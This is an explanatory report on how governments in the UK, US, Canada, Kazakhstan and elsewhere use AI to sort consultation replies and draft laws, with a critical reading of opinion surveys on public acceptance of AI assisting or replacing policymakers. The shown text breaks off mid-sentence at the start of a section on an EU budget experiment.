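# Public acceptance of governments using AI to draft policy, and the case for keeping humans in the decision loop

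## How governments use AI to make policy

Public policy is the set of aims a government adopts and the general rules it uses to pursue them, such as a tax rate, a safety standard for aircraft or a legal definition of whisky. Officials do most of the preparation. They collect evidence and opinions, analyse them, write a text, and pass it to a minister, an agency head or a parliament for a decision. In the last few years governments have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. A few even use AI drafting, in which an AI system writes the first version of a law, regulation or policy paper and officials then review it. It is hard to ask whether the public accepts these uses of AI without knowing which part of the work the AI does and who approves the result.

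Many of these systems are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how such a model works. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a text, picks one, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The paper compares the model to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation rather than a correct number. An invented statistic can therefore read as smoothly as a real one. The output will also mostly lack whatever the training text lacks, which puts countries and groups that rarely appear in that text at a disadvantage.

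### The steps of policymaking

Some political scientists describe policymaking as a series of orderly stages, while others describe a good deal of muddling through. Six steps are enough to trace how governments use AI in the process.

| Step | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering views | Search more replies, debates and existing laws than a team could read | Choose whom to ask, and whose replies to read in full |
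| Analysing | Group replies into themes, compare foreign laws, produce a first summary | Check the themes against the originals and judge what matters |
| Drafting | Write a first text, reorganise unclear passages, adapt a text for different readers | Set the aims, then correct and rewrite |
| Recommending | Lay out options and estimate their effects | Choose the option to put forward, and defend it |
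| Deciding | In principle, pick the option itself | Vote, or take the decision as minister or agency head |
| Signing | Nothing, in any of the cases below | Give the text legal force |

Fourie and colleagues divide the same work into four functions: collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting. Interpretation (comparing and analysing the material) and synthesis (combining it into a single view) both belong to the analysing step in the table. They think language models are "perhaps the most capable as drafters", and they want a named person to answer for every decision a model contributed to. CRAFT stands for the conditions they attach to all four functions: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

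The four functions do not include recommending, deciding or signing. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a similar distinction for parliaments. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), separates how a legislature acquires, organises and compares knowledge from legislative judgment, which he ties to democratic authority.

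Fourie and colleagues also assume that no part of handling information is neutral, which blurs the line between handling information and making decisions. Suppose ten thousand people write in about sewage. A model that files all their letters under one theme puts sewage at the top of the summary, while a model that splits them by river produces dozens of minor complaints. The choice of model changes what the minister reads before anyone has made a decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, makes the same point about tools that sift public input, arguing that the filter becomes part of the decision once officials rely on its output for something consequential.

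### Assistance, delegation and the human in the loop

A policy applies to everyone it describes, while casework is a decision about one person or firm, such as whether to approve a permit. For example, a law that defines "Alberta Whisky" is policy, and applying that definition to one distiller's bottle is casework. The difference matters when reading opinion research because much government AI does casework or answers routine queries, and someone who is happy to renew a licence through a chatbot may not accept AI-written laws.

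Governments can use AI for assistance, where it supplies analysis, options or text and a human decides, or for delegation, where it decides in place of a human official or representative. AI drafting counts as assistance as long as officials can change or reject the draft and some person or body then decides. If an official signs every draft without reviewing it, the arrangement is close to delegation, even though no rule or job title has changed.

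With a human in the loop, a person must approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Engineers often use the term "human on the loop" for a person who only monitors the system and can stop it, but the output takes effect if that person does nothing. A busy, tired or absent human therefore stalls the process when approval is required, but not when the human only monitors.

Approval covers only what the approver sees. A parliament that passes a bill has not approved how software sorted the letters that led to it, and most members will never have looked. A human may therefore have approved a law but not several of the steps behind it, so it makes sense to ask about each step separately.

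### Sorting public replies in the UK

One of the best-documented cases involves sorting public evidence rather than drafting policy. In 2025 a government-commissioned review of the water sector in England and Wales called for evidence from 27 February to 23 April and received over 50,000 replies, according to the Independent Water Commission, which ran the review. Consult, an AI tool built by the government, sorted the replies into themes. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a press release of October 2025, puts the sorting at around two hours and £240, with another 22 hours for experts to check the results.

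Those experts cannot have read every reply. Twenty-two hours spread over 50,000 replies is about a second and a half each, and even ten people working 22 hours each would have had about sixteen seconds per reply. They must have approved the sorting as a whole, based on some smaller check. The team did review replies from stakeholders in detail by hand.

The release also claims that Consult was at least as accurate as people. The tool's sorting matched that of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to find a match and each human group had one. The notes to the release give a fairer comparison using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the tool's labels that reviewers also assigned with the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool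 found. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The tool still did better, but by a much smaller margin. These figures come from the government that built the tool, and they measure agreement between sorters, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

Human choices also shaped the result. The campaign groups 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage gathered replies through their own surveys. The Independent Water Commission merged these replies into the main analysis where the survey questions matched the official ones, which greatly increased the number of responses to some questions, and had the rest analysed separately. Consult did not solve the old problem of how much weight to give organised campaigns in a public consultation.

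The Commission, not Consult, wrote the recommendations on water companies. The UK government's *Independent Commission for Water* leaves it to the UK and Welsh governments to respond and to consult on proposals, including possible legislation. Ministers say the tool sped up their decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, which is a claim about timing. In the terms above, Consult assists with gathering and analysing. It is past the trial stage, as officials had already used it on about 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures and on 800 replies about digital inclusion. The government advertises a saving of 75,000 working days a year, but this figure is a projection.

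AI tools that summarise and draft documents for officials may influence more policy than Consult does, though their use is less visible. At its peak, Redbox, another government tool, summarised long documents and drafted briefing notes for 5,330 officials. The government has since stopped developing it, in part because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot now come bundled with software that officials already use. A briefing note is an early step towards a recommendation, and a citizen who reads the final policy cannot tell whether a model wrote the first draft of a briefing note behind it.

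### Drafting federal rules in the United States

The US Department of Transportation wants AI to do far more of its regulatory drafting. In January 2026, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The report was based on agency records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains with toxic cargo, among other things.

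Three numbers from that report have been widely repeated, but none of them measures anything the department has done. Two come from meeting notes. According to the notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he expected that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He also set a target of 30 days from the idea to a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The third number, that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the rule-writing, comes from one attendee's memory of a presenter's sales pitch at a demonstration in December 2025.

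In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got back a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency announces a planned rule. One staff member said it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

A finished draft is also only the start of the legal procedure. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes what usually follows. The agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. It then issues a final rule with a detailed justification, often hundreds of pages long, and opponents may challenge the rule in court. Zerzan's 30 days cover only the time before the agency publishes the proposal.

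Ascher argues that under this plan the models will decide and humans will watch. That goes somewhat further than the reporting. Staff who attended the demonstration came away thinking that they would proofread the machine's output and supply the remaining 10% to 20%, which would keep humans in the loop, though in a limited role. The idea that humans would only watch came from Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official in the department's transit agency, who predicted on a conference panel that humans would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". He was forecasting where AI adoption leads, and the rule-writing plan does not depend on that forecast. Ascher's worry has firmer support in Zerzan's own standard for the drafts, "We want good enough", and in the department's loss of more than 100 attorneys since the start of 2025, who would have been among the natural reviewers.

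The project is still a plan, but a staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. In April 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the Gemini scheme as something the department had "reportedly been planning". Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear" for the whole government. However, four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to write rules this way elsewhere, and two of them doubted his claim.

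Congress has started using AI to draft bills without a plan for doing so. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that congressional staff and outside groups now write bills with Claude and ChatGPT and send them to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn ideas into legal text. One adviser to the office said its lawyers spend more time repairing these bills than they would need to write them from scratch. That is one anonymous person's judgment, though Politico spoke to eight current and former officials in all. The office has little spare capacity for extra repairs. It had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, more than half of them with under ten years' service, and it prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress. Members still vote on the bills that reach the floor, so humans decide, but others will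 know which clauses came from a chatbot only if the staff member who used it tells them.

### A whisky law in Alberta

The Canadian province of Alberta has carried AI drafting through to a law in force. In November 2025 its minister for red tape reduction, Dale Nally, announced that the province would use AI to develop Alberta Whisky Act. Castanet's *Alberta minister reportedly putting together first AI-generated legislation in Canada* carried a Canadian Press survey of the other provinces and territories, all of which except Ontario replied that they had never drafted legislation with AI. (Ontario did not answer.)

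In *Using AI to Draft Legislation*, Nate Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, says the AI would read whisky regulations from Scotland, Ireland, the United States and Canada, pick out the relevant provisions and draft initial legislative language from them. Alberta's own legislative drafters would then review every clause, with support from justice ministry lawyers. People had already decided the aim, which was to help local distillers set their product apart.

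The bill then went through the normal legislative process. Global News (2026) reported its introduction on 31 March. Alberta Municipalities' *Update from the legislature* (2026) shows that by 12 May the elected assembly had passed the bill and it was awaiting royal assent, the formal signature that turns a bill into law. The provincial liquor regulator gives the effective date as 22 May 2026 (AGLC, *Alberta Whisky Act*), while the law firm Fasken gives 21 May (*Distilled Law, Part 1*, 2026).

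It is harder to establish how much of the AI's wording survived. Nally said it analysed data and supplied the bill's building blocks, which could mean whole sections or just an outline. Randy Goebel, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has used AI to develop mock legislation, told the Canadian Press that the results so far needed changes. But he thinks legislators who use AI will replace those who don't.

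In the second part of Fasken's bulletin, on the legal site Mondaq, Nally says he chose whisky as a suitable test because no lives depend on it. The other stakes are also low. The Act sets conditions for a label, including that at least two-thirds of the grain by weight must come from Alberta, but distillers who dislike the conditions can still sell whisky without the label. Pipeline rules and taxes, by contrast, are compulsory. Alberta has shown that a legislature can take an AI-assisted draft through every formal stage. But almost nobody had reason to object to a whisky law, so a quiet reception is weak evidence of how the public would react to a tax bill drafted the same way.

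### Other parliaments and an AI "minister"

Elsewhere, AI mostly does narrower jobs, several of which Stokel-Walker describes. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag those that look intended to cause delay; staff then compare their substance. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a programme, Ulysses, that analyses and classifies legislative material and is now gaining an internal chatbot. These tools help with analysis or the technical side of drafting, and in both countries elected members still do the voting.

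In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's legislation, tested whether AI could write first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause commentary that accompanies a bill. The office ran the test as a proof of concept and was concerned about over-reliance on AI and control of its data. Explanatory notes are not legally binding, but busy members of parliament may read them instead of the clauses they explain.

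The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan. Castanet reports that the country set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in 2025 to draft, review and update its laws with AI. Mondaq describes a wider "ecosystem" of AI tools for developing and implementing regulations. Both describe an announced programme, and neither reports a finished law from it or identifies who will approve the drafts.

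In late 2026, Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used a platform called AI-Quryltai to help write a bill on children's online safety. In *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, published by the national news agency Qazinform, deputy speaker Dinara Zakiyeva explains that a legal model built on more than 800,000 legal acts helped draft the text, which contains over 120 amendments. Deputies reviewed and reworked all the proposals with outside lawyers and security experts. The bill has gone to the government for review and is not yet law.

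Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, insists that AI does not determine the content of policy. But Zakiyeva says that the platform helped to develop the measures themselves, including parental controls across all platforms and a filter that would keep unlabelled apps and games away from children. Those are policy choices, and contested ones in many countries. If the platform suggested them, it was already involved in the recommending step, even though deputies had the last word. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* lists five areas of use in the platform's full design, including analysing citizens' appeals, assessing the likely effects of a proposed rule and monitoring how a law works once it is in force.

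In September 2025 Albania's government gave a cabinet-level post, "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", to Diella, a virtual assistant it had developed with Microsoft for the e-Albania public services website. Despite the title, Diella's published role is one of the more modest government uses of AI. Mondaq lists its tasks as improving citizens' access to online services and advancing the digitisation of documents and state processes. Castanet reports that the government also hopes the appointment will help against corruption. Before the appointment, Diella had handled about a million digital inquiries and documents. This work is help with services, or at most casework, and neither account describes Diella drafting or approving laws.

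## What surveys of acceptance measure

Most polls on AI in government are about public services or AI replacing politicians, not AI drafting policy. Their results can look contradictory. In some, people expect little good from their government's use of AI, while in others large minorities would let an AI replace lawmakers. Such results often differ because the polls measured different attitudes, so it helps to separate those attitudes first.

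### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

Acceptance is a person's willingness, as reported in a survey, to let a government use AI for a stated task. Trust is the expectation that a person, an institution or a machine will act well when you cannot check for yourself. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rightful authority made a decision in a rightful way. Philosophers also use "legitimacy" for the right to rule itself, whatever the public believes. Some argue that this right comes from consent, others from fair democratic procedure or good results. A poll cannot settle who has the right to govern, since people can be wrong about it.

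Any two of the four can come apart:

| Present | Absent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Trust | A taxpayer distrusts the tax office but is happy for it to check returns with AI, because refunds will arrive sooner |
| Perceived legitimacy | Acceptance | A voter dislikes AI drafting but regards the resulting law as binding, because parliament openly voted to allow the method |
| Acceptance | Legitimacy | Most people tell a pollster that an AI may set the fuel tax, but no vote or constitution has given it that power |
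| Trust | Perceived legitimacy | A patient trusts her family doctor completely but sees no reason why the doctor should set national health policy |
| Legitimacy | Trust | A government wins a fair election, and many voters still expect it to act badly |
| Perceived legitimacy | Legitimacy | Citizens willingly obey a president who rigged his election without anyone finding out |

Polls about AI make it easy to confuse trust with a right to rule. Across the mostly rich democracies of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an average of 43% of people have low or no trust in their national government and 40% have high or moderately high trust, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). Yet even a government that most people distrust can pass a valid tax. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary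 of a year of surveys in about 70 countries, ranks AI chatbots above civil servants and faith leaders for trust, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. Being trusted doesn't give chatbots authority over anyone, just as it doesn't give family doctors the authority to write the tax code.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Suppose a government plans to raise the tax on petrol by five pence a litre and spend the money on buses. Political scientists distinguish three reasons people may see that decision as legitimate.

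Input legitimacy is the perception that citizens' views shaped the decision. Here it depends on whether drivers, hauliers and bus passengers think the finance ministry listened to them, and on whether their elected representatives voted on the tax. Throughput legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair, open and accountable. People might ask whether the ministry published its estimates, whether it met privately with haulage lobbyists but not with pensioners, and whether a named minister answered for the choice. Output legitimacy is the perception that the result is effective and good. Here that means the buses run, traffic falls, and rural workers can still afford to drive to work.

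A tax may have high output legitimacy but almost no input legitimacy if the ministry imposes it overnight and the new buses prove popular. If parliament instead passes the tax after a long and open consultation, and drivers then buy their fuel across the border, people may respect how the tax was made and still think it a failure.

AI drafting could affect input, throughput and output legitimacy differently. In the case of a fuel tax, software that sorts tens of thousands of consultation replies, as the UK government's Consult tool did for the water review, might persuade drivers that somebody had at last taken account of their letters, or that nobody had read them. If the draft exempts farm diesel and no official can explain where the exemption came from, throughput legitimacy suffers, even if the exemption is sensible. Better forecasts of who will pay might improve the tax itself. A poll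 about results alone would capture only the effect of those forecasts.

Public confidence in policymaking by humans is limited. Only 31% of people in OECD countries think that people like themselves have any influence on government decisions, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), and 32% think a government would be likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* links trust in national government most strongly to how people see the processes and outcomes of decisions on complex issues. This association does not show which comes first, but it is a good reason for surveys to ask about both processes and outcomes.

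### What the OECD asked about government AI

The OECD has surveyed trust in public institutions every two years since 2021, and the 2025 wave was the first to include this question on government AI. The OECD polled people in 33 member countries and five candidate countries, mostly between September and November. Respondents had to think about how government agencies "could use AI in the future" and rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that the agencies would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counts 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident.

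| Expected outcome | Confident | Closest kind of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% | Output |
| Lower costs | 42% | Output |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% | Throughput |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% | Throughput |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% | Throughput |
| Protection of personal information | 32% | Throughput |

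People are more confident that AI will make government cheaper and more convenient than that agencies will use it fairly and openly. None of the six outcomes in the question concerns input legitimacy, for example whether AI will give citizens more or less say. The question also does not mention laws or drafting, so most respondents probably had services and casework in mind.

The best-known result comes from counting how many of the six outcomes each person was confident of. On average, 35% were confident of none, 25% of one or two, 19% of three or four, and 22% of five or six. (The shares add to 101% because of rounding.) The OECD labels the first group "very skeptical" and the last "very positive".

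These labels exaggerate the distance between the groups. Someone who gives every item a 5 counts as very sceptical, as does someone who gives six zeros, because neither is classed as confident on any item. Someone who gives every item a 6 counts as very positive, so a one-point difference on each answer can move a person from one extreme group to the other. The 35% is best read as an upper limit on the share who expect agencies to fail on every count.

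On human oversight, 37% were confident that people would keep final authority in critical areas and 36% were not. The OECD asked what people expect, which can differ from what they want, so these figures don't show that the public is evenly divided over whether humans should stay in charge. Someone who wants human control might answer 2 because she doubts that her government will pay for it, while a 9 might come from someone who would prefer to let the computer decide but assumes that officials never give up power.

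Asking people what they want can produce a much more lopsided answer than asking what they expect. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten people preferred an AI that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical steps, even if this makes it slower. Those respondents were thinking of personal assistants rather than ministries, and they came from a different sample, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, people can be almost evenly split on what they expect of governments while a large majority favours human approval.

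### Two figures that seem to conflict with the OECD's

In November 2025 the Heartland Institute, a free-market American think tank, announced that 41% of young voters would support "sweeping government powers" for AI. The institute and the polling company Rasmussen Reports had surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025).

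Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full question. Respondents were first told that progress in AI had led some to suggest a more influential role for it, and that many Americans were unhappy with the performance of federal and state politicians, officials and agencies. They were then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Twenty per cent strongly supported this, 21% somewhat supported it, 15% somewhat opposed it, 34% strongly opposed it, and 10% were not sure.

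The other figure reached a wider public in August 2026, when CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reported that 37% of people thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project had collected that figure during 2025 in its Global Dialogues, a series of online sessions with about 1,000 people each. CleanTechnica put it next to results from a later round, so a reader could easily take them all for one new survey. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6% of participants in the later round agreed. However, that round compared AI with "elected representatives", who are not the same people as government representatives in a country without free elections.

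| | OECD | Rasmussen Reports | Collective Intelligence Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Adults in 33 member countries | Likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | People recruited online in about 70 countries |
| What they judged | Whether agencies will use AI well | A plan to move most policymaking from lawmakers to a future AI | Whether AI could decide better than their representatives |
| Headline result | 35% confident of none of six outcomes | 41% in support | 37% agree |

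### What the wording does

The 37% figure measures belief that an AI could choose better policies, and someone may believe this without wanting an AI to choose, just as a chess player may want to play her own game even though she knows a computer would pick better moves. In the later Global Dialogues round, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them as the best way to handle community decisions. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so the low figure for AI does not show a special dislike of machines. About half preferred an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves.

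Heartland asked about support, which is closer to acceptance. But the words "if AI continues to improve" remove one of the main objections, since respondents can imagine a system that no longer makes mistakes. The opening complaint about officials also gives respondents a reason to say yes, with no matching sentence about errors, bias or who would control the system. The Washington Times (2025) printed the question without that opening, so its readers could not see that respondents had been given this reason.

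The poll's other two proposals also began with bad news, about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and about wars. Support was 36% for letting an AI determine individual rights and 35% for letting one control the world's largest militaries. The three proposals would transfer very different powers, yet support for them stayed within six points. Many respondents may have been expressing a general mood rather than weighing each plan. The data cannot rule out that a third of young voters favour all three, but omitting the introductions for a random half of the sample would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

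The question also offered no middle option, such as having AI write first drafts for lawmakers to rewrite. Respondents who favored that had to support replacing most lawmakers, oppose any such transfer, or say "not sure". Therefore, neither the 41% nor the 49% who were opposed measures opinion on AI drafting.

### Politicians as the yardstick

People may agree that AI could decide better than their representatives because they think highly of AI or because they think poorly of their representatives. Distrust of government is common. CleanTechnica cites a Pew Research Center figure that just 17% of Americans trust the government to do what is right. In The Washington Times, Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, interpreted the Heartland result as reflecting young people's dissatisfaction with human government more than optimism about technology.

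Surveys comparing AI with politicians found sizeable support for AI well before ChatGPT existed. Bischof (2019) reported on a survey by Spain's IE University of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, in which a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. In the same survey, 70% thought that unchecked innovation could do more harm than good to society.

Distrust of government can also explain how the OECD's results fit with the others. The OECD's question is about AI used by the government, and people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about the outcome. A voter who thinks her ministers are incompetent may well agree that an AI would decide better than they do. She may also give a 1 to the idea that those ministers will use AI fairly, cheaply or safely. She would then be counted in both the 37% and the 35% without contradicting herself.

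The Collective Intelligence Project's headline is that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* appears to report the same result as two separate figures, with 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. Those figures don't establish the headline claim. If everyone who trusts officials also trusts a chatbot, only 30% trust the chatbot alone. If nobody trusts both, the share is 58%. Where the true share falls in that range can't be determined from these totals. People also chose their chatbot and can stop using it at any time, while many of them voted against the official.

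### "Don't know" and "not sure"

On each item of the OECD's question, 9% to 11% of people answered "don't know", and adding neutral answers brings the share to about a quarter. Half of all respondents said they had only a general idea of what AI means, and another 8% were not familiar with the term. The OECD warns against treating the answers as informed, stable attitudes. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that international comparisons are also difficult, because awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question people find clear in one country may confuse them in another.

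How an analyst treats respondents who are not sure can change the result. In the Heartland poll, excluding the 10% who were not sure raises support for an AI policymaker from 41% to 46%, while counting them as opponents raises opposition from 49% to 59%. The Washington Times reported that at least six in ten respondents opposed handing over policy, military and rights decisions, which is roughly the result of counting unsure respondents as opponents. Actual opposition was 49% on policy and 56% on each of the others. For the 37%, the project's summary does not separate the remaining 63% into people who disagreed and people who had no view, so calling them a majority against AI would be a guess.

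### Who was in the sample

Heartland surveyed only likely voters under 40, so its 41% does not describe Americans in general. It is also weak evidence that young people are keen on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports on a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 45% expected AI to harm their careers and 10% expected it to help. The pollster's three-point margin of error covers only random sampling error, not any bias from a leading introduction or from differences between people who agree to take a poll and people who don't.

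The Global Dialogues have a bigger sampling problem. The project recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online studies, and in the later round 67% of participants were under 35. It states there that the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll", although its summary of the 2025 rounds speaks of "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested the second description on the first seven rounds. Hadfield, who works at the project, divides the world into groups by country, gender and age and compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world's population, q:

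GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The seven rounds averaged 0.34, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups to match the world's population. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable because a thousand people cannot fill 2,699 groups. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.79.

Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few respondents then represent millions of people. Hadfield calculates that after weighting, an average round of 1,075 people is as precise as a random sample of 189. For a result of 37%, that widens the margin of error from about three points to about seven, giving a range from 30% to 44%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes agreement as rising slightly with each round between March and August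 2025, but changes that small could easily be noise. Weighting also cannot help if the young, urban Indians who join Prolific think differently about AI from those who don't.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* reports that respondents spent 15 to 60 minutes in a session where they discussed the issues and looked for common ground. This may produce more considered answers than a questionnaire alone, but they come from people who have just spent time talking about AI.

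The OECD's samples are larger and much better balanced, though in many countries they are probably not random either. Its *Survey Methodology* states that the 2025 wave followed the earlier method. The OECD explains that in 2023 this meant filling quotas for age, gender, education and region in most countries. In Ireland, the national statistics office (CSO) matched 6,000 members of an opt-in online panel to a simulated random sample from census data. People who avoid the internet are hard to reach through online panels, and if they are also wary of AI, actual confidence is lower than the published figure. The OECD average also gives every country equal weight, so Iceland counts for as much as the United Kingdom.

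### What the sponsors wanted to know

The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, had an interest in finding high acceptance, because its Emerging Issues Center exists to warn of threats to liberty and free markets. Its *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025) presented the results as "shocking" and as evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory". The release also described many young voters as "ready" to hand over authority, although the question was about a proposal that depended on future progress. Six months earlier, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a poll with the same sponsor, had led with the 72% of voters who were concerned about AI. None of this means that anyone invented answers, and Heartland published the full question wording, which lets readers see the problem with it.

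The other two sponsors also have interests. The Collective Intelligence Project promotes public participation in decisions about AI, and a finding that people distrust their representatives but want to decide for themselves suits that cause. It has also put its data online, and its own staff produced the harshest measurement of its samples. The OECD advises governments on AI and reads its survey as support for its own framework for trustworthy AI. The survey's six outcomes are all benefits or safeguards that a well-run government would want to claim. Respondents could doubt those promises, but no item let them say they would rather the government did not use AI at all.

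## AI that assists officials and AI that decides for them

Researchers often conclude that people will accept AI as an adviser to government but not as a decision-maker. There is good evidence that people prefer an AI adviser to an AI decision-maker, but weaker evidence that they are willing to have the adviser at all. In Britain, a large share of the public doesn't want AI in either role. The difference between preference and willingness matters for AI drafting, which formally counts as assistance but can leave the human with very little to decide.

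### Four questions in the UK and Japan

In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in the UK and Japan through the online panels of YouGov and Rakuten Insight. They asked respondents to think about how AI might advance over the next few years and to rate uses of it "in politics" from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) reports the answers to two questions about parliament, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) covers two questions about government offices. Each paper uses answers from about 990 people in the UK and just over 2,100 in Japan.

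| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Performing simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Performing complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls from each row to the next in both countries. In the UK, average support is 0.72 points lower for AI that decides for members of parliament (MPs) than for AI that helps them. In Japan, that gap is only 0.27 points, smaller than the gap between simple and complex office work (0.33). Japanese respondents seem to care about the type of task at least as much as about who has the final say.

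Part of the British drop probably comes from the wording. The question about help describes MPs taking "better decisions", while the question about replacing politicians mentions robots and no benefit. Still, the wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop. British graduates, for example, were more favourable than other people to AI that helps MPs, but not to AI that replaces them.

The two questions about government offices refer to AI "performing" a task, which it can do with or without an official who approves the result. One respondent may have pictured software that fills in a form for a clerk to check, while another may have pictured software that refuses a benefit claim by itself. The answers are therefore limited evidence of how people view assistance and delegation. They do suggest that people see difficult administrative work as close to politics, since the UK averages for complex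 tasks and for helping MPs are almost the same. Pickering and colleagues see a similar resemblance in data from König's 2023 study of German attitudes, which used similar questions.

### Is the public "open" to AI as a tool?

Almost half of UK respondents chose the lowest score, "do not support at all", for AI that only helps MPs. The team's popular article, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, therefore overstates British support when it describes people as "open to MPs using AI as a tool".

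For AI that assists officials, 48% of British respondents gave a 1 and the overall average was 2.12, so everyone else must have averaged about 3.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. For AI that decides, nearly four in five gave a 1, and the rest must have averaged just under 3. Those who don't refuse outright are therefore lukewarm about both roles, and the main difference between the roles is how many people refuse. Roughly three in ten respondents, at least, refuse AI as a decision-maker but not as a helper.

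The word "open" is partly defensible, because the scale runs from no support to complete support, so a 2 could mean a little support rather than mild opposition. On that reading, just over half of British respondents give AI assistance at least some support, which would justify saying that many people are open to it, as Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study*, a press release about the survey, does. But the release says they are open to MPs using AI to sift evidence, analyse data or test policies, and none of the four survey questions mentions these tasks. People might well like these uses more than the vague idea of AI "supporting parliamentarians". Respondents might also have had a worse use in mind, such as drafting speeches. The popular article opens with Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, criticising colleagues who used ChatGPT for that.

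*Support for AI in Public Administration* has a milder version of the same problem. It describes citizens in Japan and the UK as "relatively open" to AI in routine administration. That fits Japan, where the average is just above the midpoint, but the UK average of 2.72 is below it. The averages exclude a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one because those respondents answered "don't know" or skipped a question the analysis needed. The survey ran online, so like the OECD's it may overstate support.

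British opposition to AI decision-makers looks very different from the 41% support in the Heartland Institute's poll of young Americans. Age and country may explain some of the difference. The wording may also contribute, because Heartland opened with a complaint about politicians and Pickering and colleagues included nothing similar.

### An experiment on the EU budget

In a survey like this one, each person rates both roles and can see that the researchers are contrasting them. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, avoided this with a vignette experiment, in which each person reads and judges only one randomly assigned version of a short scenario. In April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, 572 people in Germany read about how the European Union sets its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, and only the description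 of who had decided on it differed.

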